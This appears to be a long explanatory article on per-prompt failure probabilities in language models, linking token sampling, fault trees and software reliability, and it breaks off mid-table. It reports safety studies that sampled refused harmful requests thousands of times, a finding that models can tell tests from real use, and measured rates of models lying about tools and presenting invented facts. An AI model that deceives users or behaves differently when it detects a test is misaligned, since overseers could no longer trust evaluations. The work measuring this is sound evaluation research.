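# Sampling randomness and per-prompt failure probabilities in generative models

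## How a language model samples its answers, and what a fault tree asks for

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and in most uses the software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question in different ways, some harmless and some not. The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to a prompt x is a failure when the model and its settings are fixed. The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers: system instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the user's message.

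Researchers who test language models want this number to know how often a model goes wrong. Safety engineers want it to estimate how likely an accident is. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to failures of single components and needs a probability for each one. For a pump or a relay, that probability can come from a failure record. It is harder to assign one to a language model that gave a harmful answer once and might have given a harmless one to the same prompt.

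### From scores to a sampled answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model works with a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. For the text so far, the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

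$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next token. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between scores matter, because the odds of token i against token j are $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$. Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds.

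Suppose a shop tells its customer-service assistant to refuse refunds after thirty days, and a customer asks for one on day forty. In this invented example, only three tokens can begin the answer: "No" with a score of 3, "Yes" with 1 and "Perhaps" with 0. At temperature 1.0, the exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives the probabilities, with "No" at about 84%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 6, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 403.43, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "No" rises to about 98%.

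| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.1, the two less likely tokens together have a probability of about two in a billion. The formula is undefined at zero because it would divide by zero, so software that offers a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Hydari and Iqbal note a small difference between greedy decoding and the mathematical limit as temperature approaches zero. If several tokens tie for the top score, the limit splits the probability equally among them, whereas a greedy decoder picks one by a fixed rule, typically the first in the vocabulary.

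Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the random pick to throwing a dart. The dart lands at a uniformly random point on a line of length 1, which is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. At temperature 1.0, "No" takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.844, "Yes" from 0.844 to 0.958, and "Perhaps" the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.9 makes the answer begin with "Yes". On a computer, the dart's position is a number from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state.

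The software then adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes fresh scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Aboulalaâ shows that choosing one token at a time yields an exact sample from the distribution over whole answers, so an answer with a total probability of 2 percent appears in 2 percent of runs. Even the most likely answer may hardly ever appear. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the model would choose it at all 100 steps in only about one run in 38,000.

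At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every token some probability. Aboulalaâ estimates that implausible tokens together get perhaps 3 percent of the probability at each step, which makes at least one of them almost certain to appear in a 500-token answer. A single such token can derail the rest of the answer, so deployed chat systems commonly remove the least likely tokens before drawing one. In nucleus sampling, the usual method, the software keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from the group. This matters for rare failures because removing tokens makes some answers impossible, whereas otherwise any answer the model could spell out has a probability above zero, though often a tiny one.

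### The failure probability of one prompt

Whether an answer counts as a failure is up to a judge, which may be a person or a classifier. Write J(x, y) = 1 when the judge counts answer y to prompt x as a failure. Then

$$p(x) = \sum_{y:\, J(x,y)=1} p(y \mid x)$$

which is the total probability of all the answers to x that are failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the same quantity under the name "query-risk". Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write it as a sum over all harmful answers up to a fixed length.

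In the refund case, let a failure be any answer that grants the late refund. Suppose that 90 percent of the continuations after "Yes" grant it, half of those after "Perhaps", and 1 percent of those after "No", where the answer opens with a refusal and goes on to make an exception. At temperature 1.0,

$$p(x) = 0.844 \times 0.01 + 0.114 \times 0.9 + 0.042 \times 0.5 \approx 0.132$$

The most likely opening is the right one, but the prompt still produces a failure with probability about 0.13. Sampling only the first token at temperature 0.5, with the rest unchanged, would lower this to about 0.027. So p(x) depends on the model and its settings as well as the prompt, and an estimate made at one temperature does not apply at another. It also depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge that scores answers on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75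 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have given figures at least as high.

Nobody can carry out the sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and answers are usually much longer. Analysts estimate p(x) instead, most simply by drawing many answers to the same prompt and taking the share that fail.

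For a deterministic classifier, the failure probability p(x) on any given input is either 0 or 1. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs for an aircraft's emergency braking system. Once trained and fixed, the network always gives the same response to the same image, so it gets that image either always right or always wrong. Pai expresses this with an indicator, equivalent to p(x) here, that equals 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right. If such a network gets 1 percent of images wrong, it gets those same images wrong every time. A language model with greedy decoding also gives one answer per prompt, so its p(x) is 0 or 1, although small numerical differences can make a server's answers vary even at temperature zero.

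### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis goes back to 1961, when engineers used it to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system (Jahanian, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025). The analyst starts from the accident under study, called the top event, and works down through its causes to the leaves of the tree, called basic events. The analyst assigns a probability to each basic event. Gates connect the events in the tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does.

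How far down to extend a fault tree is a matter of judgement. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the classic manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advises an analyst who wants a failure probability to stop at component failures for which data are obtainable. For a language model, this means that the tokens, scores and random draws are all covered by a single leaf, the event that the model's answer is a failure.

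The usual calculation assumes that basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the others unchanged. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, give the resulting rules. For inputs with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

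The rule for the OR gate works backwards: it takes the chance that none of the inputs occurs and subtracts it from 1.

The refund case makes a small tree with two gates, whose top event is that the shop pays a refund against its own rule. This happens if the assistant grants the refund and an automatic payment check then lets it through, or if a clerk pays one out by mistake. The assistant's leaf has probability 0.132, as computed above. Suppose the payment check misses one improper refund in ten and the clerk's mistake has probability 0.002. The AND gate gives 0.132 × 0.1 = 0.0132. The OR gate above it gives 1 − (1 − 0.0132)(1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.0152, so the top event has probability about 1.5 percent. Multiplying at the AND gate is valid only if the payment check is no more likely to miss refunds that the assistant wrongly grants than other improper refunds.

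Jahanian describes how engineers normally calculate the probability for a hardware leaf from its failure rate and the time between tests. In one of his examples, a valve fails at a rate of 1.5 times per million hours and is tested once a year, which gives a probability of about 0.0066 that it is out of order at a given moment. A longer gap between tests would raise that probability because the valve would have more time to fail. A frozen language model does not wear out, so the assistant's leaf is what Jahanian lists as a "fixed probability" event. It has no failure rate from which to calculate the probability, and the analyst has to get the number from somewhere else.

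### Chance and ignorance

Engineers sort the uncertainty in such figures into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the analyst does not know. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call aleatory uncertainty a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty a property of the observer. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. In training material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uncertainty about how many times a safety relief valve operates before it fails is aleatory, and uncertainty about the "true value" of a quantity in the risk model is epistemic.

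Both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty arise with p(x). If an analyst knew that p(x) was exactly 0.132 for the refund prompt, it would still be uncertain whether the next answer would fail, and further sampling could not settle it. That uncertainty is aleatory. More realistically, the analyst does not know p(x) and has to estimate it. If 13 of 100 sampled answers fail, the estimate is 13 percent, but a true value anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent would fit the count reasonably well. If 1,300 of 10,000 fail, the plausible range narrows to between 12.3 and 13.7 percent. The additional draws remove most of this epistemic uncertainty, but they do not change the probability that the next answer fails.

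*It's all in your head* (2026) describes a similar case, a program that outputs 1 with some chance f, which is a property of the program whether or not anyone knows it. Someone who knows only f, and who regards the order of the runs as uninformative, should expect a 1 on the next run with probability f. Likewise, someone who knows only p(x) about the coming draw should use it as the probability of failure. Someone who does not know p(x) has to spread belief over its possible values. Li and colleagues give an example from structural engineering. If a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both are normally distributed, it fails with a probability of 0.27 percent. But an engineer rarely knows those four inputs exactly, so the 0.27 percent is itself uncertain. According to NRC guidance, a probabilistic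 risk assessment characterises aleatory uncertainty, the randomness of the events in the model. Uncertainty about the numbers in its leaves is additional.

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on what the analyst knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. For a language model such prediction is practical, because the random draw comes from a pseudo-random generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run is reproducible if the generator's state, the model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment are all the same. Anyone who has all of these can work out the next answer in advance, so for that person the draw involves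 no chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that test, an investigator without the generator's state can fairly treat the draw as chance. Uncertainty about p(x) is epistemic for everybody, because p(x) follows from the model's weights, the settings, the prompt and the judge's rule, and is unknown only because the sum is too long to compute.

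### Where the chance might lie

People disagree about where the chance in a model failure comes from, so it is still unclear which number to write into the leaf. Angell and colleagues place it in the sampling of the answer. They object that safety tests usually sample only one or a few answers per prompt and so neglect the spread of answers that a single prompt can produce. On their view, the refund prompt has its own failure probability, here 0.132.

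Pai's formula for a deterministic network treats the input as random and the response to each input as fixed. The failure probability is the share of incoming inputs that the network gets wrong. An analyst applying this to the shop would estimate how often customers send messages that the assistant gets wrong.

Pai reports that the prevailing guidelines for conventional aviation software "intentionally avoid concepts of quantitative reliability or failure probability". They require developers to find and correct mistakes through a disciplined process that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. On this view, a program that mishandles the refund prompt has a defect and will keep mishandling that prompt until someone fixes it.

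The choice makes a large difference in the refund tree. With 0.132 in the assistant's leaf, the top event has a probability of 1.5 percent. If the assistant is certain to fail on this prompt, the leaf becomes 1 and that probability rises to about 10 percent. If the assistant never fails on this prompt, only the clerk's 0.2 percent remains.

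## The view that every prompt has its own failure probability

Proponents of this view argue that each prompt x has a definite failure probability, p(x), whether or not anyone has measured it. On their view, an engineer can treat a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten like a switch that sticks one time in ten. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, describe a model's reliability on a given prompt as "a latent stochastic property", latent because it can't be determined from a single answer.

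Experiments can test this view. If it is correct, a prompt that is refused at first should sometimes get a harmful answer later with nothing changed, and a prompt that fails often in one batch of answers should fail often in the next.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues ran the largest test of the first consequence. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They sent the requests, unchanged and without jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training), to five models whose weights anyone can download and which were trained to refuse such requests.

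They generated one answer per request from each model by greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million answers. Their automatic judge scored every answer, and they counted the requests that received at least one harmful one.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
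| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B responds harmfully to 1 of 313 requests (0.3 percent) under greedy decoding and to 56 (17.9 percent) under repeated sampling. The increase over greedy decoding ranges from sixfold to sixtyfold. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. The order reverses after 1,000 answers per request, and at 10,000 Llama's rate is ten percentage points higher.

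The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so the greedy column does not show what a single sampled answer would give. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more answers at the same temperature, so a change of temperature cannot explain that rise.

The 74.0 percent in the right-hand column is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. A request counts once whether it failed in one answer or in 5,000, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of answers that were harmful. A request with p(x) = 0.0001 has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and many of the requests in that column may have a p(x) of about that size. Some researchers want this kind of count. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language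 Models* (2026) treats an interaction as unsafe if any sampled answer is, on the ground that a safety test should look at what a model is capable of producing. A fault tree's leaf needs p(x) itself. The count is of little use there because it depends on how many answers the tester chose to draw.

### Adding up paths instead of drawing answers

If p(x) is a definite quantity, it should be possible to measure it by a second method. Kapoor and colleagues use the model's token probabilities instead of sampling. They treat the possible answers as a tree that grows from the prompt, with one branch for each possible next token. "Harmful reachability" is the total probability of all paths, up to a fixed length, that the judge marks as harmful. When the paths are as long as whole answers, it equals p(x). The full tree is far too large to search, so at each node they keep only the most likely tokens,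 stopping once these cover 99 percent of the probability or number two, whichever comes first. They limit paths to eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 paths. They record the probability of the branches they cut as unknown and do not rescale the rest.

Suppose the analyst keeps only the two most likely openings for the refund prompt, "No" and "Yes". The harmful paths through them have a total probability of 0.844 × 0.01 + 0.114 × 0.9 ≈ 0.111. The discarded opening, "Perhaps", has probability 0.042, and any share of that could be harmful, so p(x) must lie between 0.111 and 0.153. The full sum, 0.132, falls within this range. The range is certain to contain p(x) if the judge has labelled the kept paths correctly, whereas a range estimated by sampling is only probably right.

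That condition is demanding when a path is eight tokens long, because eight tokens make about half a sentence and the judge has to guess how it will continue.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 100 harmful requests from another public set, JailbreakBench, again unaltered. Four models refused every request under greedy decoding, but their harmful reachability differed by up to a hundredfold. It was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. As a check, they drew 100 full answers to each of 540 altered versions of 30 of the requests and had a different model judge them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to fail more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model (1 would mean identical orderings). That is good enough to order prompts by risk, but I would not read the 0.211 as a failure probability. An investigator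 who needs a number for a leaf would do better to sample full answers.

### The same prompts in a second batch

Broadwater and Broadwater tested the second consequence, that risky prompts stay risky. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety test set arranged by type of risk, through the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, drawing five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same, at 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

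Of the 771 prompts that failed in the short run, 764 failed again in the long one. If every prompt had carried the same 7.5 percent risk, about 1,840 prompts would have failed in the short run and nearly all 5,694 in the long one. Instead, 4,140 prompts had no failures in 150 answers. The risk is concentrated in particular prompts and persists from one run to the next. A smaller model, Gemma 3n E4B, showed the same pattern at a lower level. In both runs, 0.63 percent of its answers were unsafe, while the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

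The wording of a prompt helps predict whether a model will fail on it. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple predictor on the text of the prompts and the results of the short run, then used it to rank the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not yet failed. During the long run, Qwen failed at least once on 16.0 percent of these prompts, and on 40.8 percent of the tenth ranked riskiest. Five answers without a failure therefore left differences in p(x) undetected, and those differences depended on what the prompts asked.

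### Ordinary questions to commercial chatbots

This evidence comes only from small models with public weights, and from requests that a model ought to refuse. Angell and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test models that reason before answering or conversations of more than one turn. A defender of p(x) needs to show that large commercial systems also vary in their responses to a fixed prompt, including ordinary questions that aren't meant to trick the model.

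The best evidence of this kind comes from Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They tested the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama current in March 2026 with 30 questions about suicide. Some questions asked for statistics, some for support and some for information that could help a person harm themselves. They sent each chatbot each question 100 times through its public app and 100 times through its programming interface for developers, which gave 30,000 answers. A classifier, which agreed with human coders on 289 of 300 answers, recorded whether each answer addressed the question directly.

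The questions and the method come from a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, for which 13 psychiatrists and psychologists rated the risk of answering each question. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such work, confirms that the study put each of 30 questions to each of three chatbots 100 times, for 9,000 answers. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones.

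The 2026 results cover 300 combinations of question, chatbot and access route. In 222 of them, the chatbot did the same thing all 100 times. In the other 78 it varied, and in 37 of those the share of direct answers was between 10 and 90 percent. When asked whether suicide can ever be justified, for example, ChatGPT answered directly 43 times in 100 through the programming interface, and Gemini 71 times. Variation was more common on high-risk and very-high-risk questions, occurring in 39 of 110 combinations, compared with 39 of the remaining 190.

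So intermediate values of p(x) do occur in commercial systems, but most combinations looked like a deterministic classifier, at least as far as 100 answers can show. Cantor and colleagues call directness a coarse measure of safety, and a direct answer is not always a failure. When someone asks for help with suicidal thoughts, for example, the right response is a direct answer that gives a crisis line.

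The app and the API often gave very different results for the same question. Claude answered one very-high-risk question directly 100 times out of 100 through the API and never through the app. Such differences fit the definition of p(x), because the prompt includes the system instructions and the app may add its own. The app may also add filters outside the model, in which case the measured rate describes the whole product, not the model alone. The rate also depends on the model version. One of the 2025 researchers recalls, in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), that ChatGPT answered one high-risk question every time. A newer ChatGPT model answered the same question directly 70 times out of 100 through the API and 30 through the app.

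Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test on three versions of GPT-5 with their default reasoning switched on. GPT-5.1 answered the very-high-risk questions directly 13.67 percent of the time on average, but almost all of these answers came from a single question, which it answered directly 81 percent of the time. Four of the six researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, so their comparisons with that product need some caution, but the single-question result does not depend on those comparisons.

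### What the judge counts

Fallible judges are a more serious problem for the repeated-sampling studies than model size. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much can hang on them. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The settings also removed the least likely tokens at each step. With one answer per request, in the main part of their study, none of their three automatic judges had found a single success on this model. With 100 answers, the judges disagreed widely on how many requests had succeeded at least once:

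| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal inspection by a person | about 42% |

The first judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it is garbled, and almost any request will produce some garbled text in 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues describe the inspection as one author's subjective judgement, and they did not repeat the experiment. Even so, 42 percent is 21 of the 50 requests, on a model that had looked perfect when it answered each request once. They interpret this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of unsafe behaviour, and leave open how much incoherent answers inflate the counts.

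The same worry applies more strongly to Angell and colleagues' table, because they drew a hundred times as many answers. If their judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63 percent of the requests that never really failed would still appear in the right-hand column. The figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how large this error could be. If all 56 of its flagged requests were false alarms, and the judge made mistakes equally often on every model's answers, then about 18 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's requests would be in the column by mistake, and genuine failures would have to account for most of the 74.0 percent. But the judge could make mistakes more often on Llama's answers, for instance if Llama produces more muddled text than Olmo at temperature 1.0.

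Measured failure rates also depend on what counts as failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to expose faults in electronic components quickly. The study ran about 90 prompts through four models, including the commercial GPT-4o, with 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero and fewer at higher temperatures. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma 3n E4B failed 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3 percent. When incoherent answers and answers that merely failed to refuse also counted, the rates rose to 19.5 and 7.8 percent. Repeated answers should hardly differ at temperature zero, so these rates mostly reflect differences between prompts.

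Defenders of p(x) can accept all this, because the judge is part of the definition, just as an engineer's failure probability for a valve depends on what counts as stuck. The judge used in practice, however, may not be counting the harm that the fault tree is about. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, a person who checked 200 answers agreed with the automatic judge on 80 percent of them and rejected about a fifth of the answers that the judge had called failures. When failures are rare, a person can read every flagged answer for a single prompt and remove the false alarms. Finding the failures that the judge missed takes much more reading.

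### Who sends the same prompt ten thousand times?

Users don't send the same request 10,000 times, so critics can fairly ask how such an experiment relates to real use. Angell and colleagues reply that language models receive billions of queries a day from a very large number of people. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it gives one harmful answer a day on average.

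The reply does not require identical queries, because the expected number of failures is the sum of p(x) over all the prompts that arrive. Drawing 10,000 answers to one prompt only measures one term of that sum, much as an engineer might cycle one relay thousands of times to learn how often it sticks. Broadwater uses a simple version of the calculation, multiplying volume by the average failure rate, and warns that it treats answers as independent when conditions on a shared server might link them.

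The reply is weaker if it means that many people asking roughly the same thing share one p(x). Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, and they call the estimate for a single query "a poor proxy for deployment behavior". Exact repeats do occur, especially when software sends a fixed text or retries a failed step. But a user who repeats a question within a conversation sends a longer prompt each time, each with its own p(x). To forecast harm from measurements on single prompts, an analyst must also know which prompts people send and how often. Angell and colleagues used fixed test sets and left modeling everyday prompts to future work.

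## The view that the chance lies in which prompt arrives

Like Pai's sign detector, an ordinary program that starts from the same state each time either always works or always fails on a given input. Even so, engineers who assess safety-critical software have assigned probabilities to its failures for decades. They locate the chance in the arrival of inputs, because nobody knows when an input that the program mishandles will come.

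Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall some software experts telling them thirty years earlier that probability does not apply to programs, because programs fail systematically. It is now generally agreed that programs do fail systematically, in that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. But the circumstances are "a stochastic process" (Rushby, 2013, *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*), so there is a probability of meeting the ones that trigger a bug.

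Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) make the same point about a thrown die in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. As with the coin toss described earlier, the result is a matter of chance only to people who lack the physical details of the throw. They think it is a mistake to treat the result as a property of the die, much like explaining a road accident by a tendency in the cars. For software, this means that a failure probability describes a program together with the stream of inputs it receives.

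### Probability of failure on demand

The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, where a demand is one occasion on which the program has to act. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends it for safety systems that act only when something else has become dangerous, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines it as the proportion of failures in an imagined endless sequence of independently selected demands.

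How often each kind of input occurs in use is called the operational profile. If the profile gives input x the probability π(x), and f(x) equals 1 where the program fails and 0 where it works, then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x \pi(x)\, f(x)$$

The program determines f and its users determine π. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, pictures this as an urn of balls, each labelled with an input. A ball is black if the program fails on that input and white if it works, and common inputs have more balls. Each ball's colour is fixed, but the colour of the next ball drawn is uncertain. If the ball is put back and the urn stirred after each draw, every draw has the same chance of being black. Each draw is then a Bernoulli trial, which has two possible outcomes with fixed probabilities.

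Treating demands as Bernoulli trials makes test results easy to interpret. A program with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would get through 4,602 demands without a failure only about 1 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 4,602 demands can be 99 percent confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, as Bishop and colleagues explain. They class the uncertainty about the next demand as aleatory and the remaining doubt about the pfd as epistemic.

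British engineers used this kind of testing on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement was a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant, and extensive tests with representative inputs later supported that figure.

### When the treatment holds

Ladkin (2015) sets out the conditions this arithmetic depends on in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The program must start each demand from the same state, so that earlier demands don't influence later ones. Testers must detect every failure. The software must stay the same, because a changed program counts as "a new item" according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the international standard for safety-related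 electronic systems. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use.

Small departures from the profile can matter a great deal. Ladkin describes critical software with a maintenance mode in which the normal function routinely fails. A particular combination of input values switches this mode on, and the supplier's operating records usually contain no example of that combination. A customer whose inputs otherwise match the records but occasionally include that combination will see failures that one would not expect from the records.

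Suppose the shop from the refund case also runs an ordinary program that checks whether an order is still within the thirty-day limit, and that the program ignores the year when it counts the days. A customer who bought something on 1 December and asks for a refund on 10 January is ten days late, but the program gets a negative number of days and approves the request. It makes this mistake every time it receives such a request. If 1 request in 1,000 triggers the mistake in July and 1 in 20 does in January, the pfd is 0.001 in July and 0.05 in January, although the code is the same. A test on July's requests would therefore give a figure fifty times too low for January. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

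A frozen language model easily meets the condition about starting states, because it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding software puts into the next prompt. Messages in one conversation depend on one another, but a tester can avoid this problem by picking prompts at random from a large log.

The profile is harder to establish. Ladkin argues that everything an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and that hardly any such sequence occurs twice. He cannot see how anyone could show that the same sequences will occur in the future. Prompts that contain a whole conversation have the same problem. But his condition is stricter than the statistics require. If past and future prompts are random draws from one stream, the share of failures in the first set is a fair estimate of the share in the second, even if no prompt recurs.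 The analyst has to defend the assumption that the stream has stayed the same, which is never quite true for a popular chatbot.

### Averaging over prompts that sometimes fail

The engineers' formula assumes that each input always fails or never does. Ladkin sketches how to relax this for a program that contains one operation with an unpredictable result. The analyst splits the program at that point and treats each possible result as the start of a separate, deterministic program. With many such operations the number of combinations explodes, and a language model performs one at every token. But the per-prompt failure probability already sums over all the combinations, so p(x) can simply take the place of f(x):

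$$P = \sum_x \pi(x)\, p(x)$$

P, the average failure probability, is the mean of p(x) over the prompts that a system receives. Someone who holds that all the chance lies in which inputs arrive can reach the same formula by counting the starting state of the random-number generator as part of the input. Every run is then deterministic, and p(x) is the share of starting states for which prompt x leads to a failure. The measurements of p(x) on fixed prompts are therefore consistent with this view.

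Suppose that 2 percent of the messages to the shop's assistant are late refund requests, each with the failure probability of 0.132 worked out earlier, and that all other messages have a failure probability of 0.001. Then P = 0.02 × 0.132 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0036. If late requests rise to 10 percent of messages after Christmas, P rises to about 0.014, nearly four times as high, even though the model, its settings and every p(x) are unchanged.

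A tester can estimate P without measuring p(x) for any prompt. The tester picks a prompt at random from real traffic, samples one answer and has it judged. The probability that this answer is a failure is exactly P, so the share of failures over many such prompts estimates P. A second answer to the same prompt would usually add less information about P than an answer to a new prompt, and it would add none if every prompt either always failed or never did.

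Systems with the same P can fail in different ways. Suppose that Systems A, B and C all have a P of 1 percent. In System A, every prompt has a failure probability of 1 percent. In System B, one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. In System C, one prompt in ten has a failure probability of 10 percent and the rest never fail. A tester who samples one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts should expect about 100 failures from each system, give or take ten. The count follows the same distribution in all three, so no analysis of the count can tell the systems apart.

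The system's owner would want to know which kind it is, because sending the riskiest 1 percent of prompts to a human would stop every failure in System B, but only a tenth of those in System C and a hundredth of those in System A. P alone is also little use once the profile changes. A tester who knew only that the shop's assistant failed on 0.36 percent of messages could not have worked out the rate after Christmas, because that depends on the risk of late refund requests in particular. Reliability theory has a counterpart to p(x), the "difficulty" of a demand in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, but sampling one answer per prompt does not measure it.

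### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

OpenAI has tried this approach on a large scale with a method it calls deployment simulation. The method is described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and, in more detail, in the full paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The team uniformly samples users' messages from recent conversations with a released model and keeps the conversation up to and including each message as the prompt. An unreleased model then writes a new reply to replace the original, and automatic judges check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast, and after release the same judges measure the rate in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between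 August 2025 and March 2026.

Real prompts have a further advantage because language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of conversations from standard test sets as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

For GPT-5.4, the team replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. These are six of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 answers:

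| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
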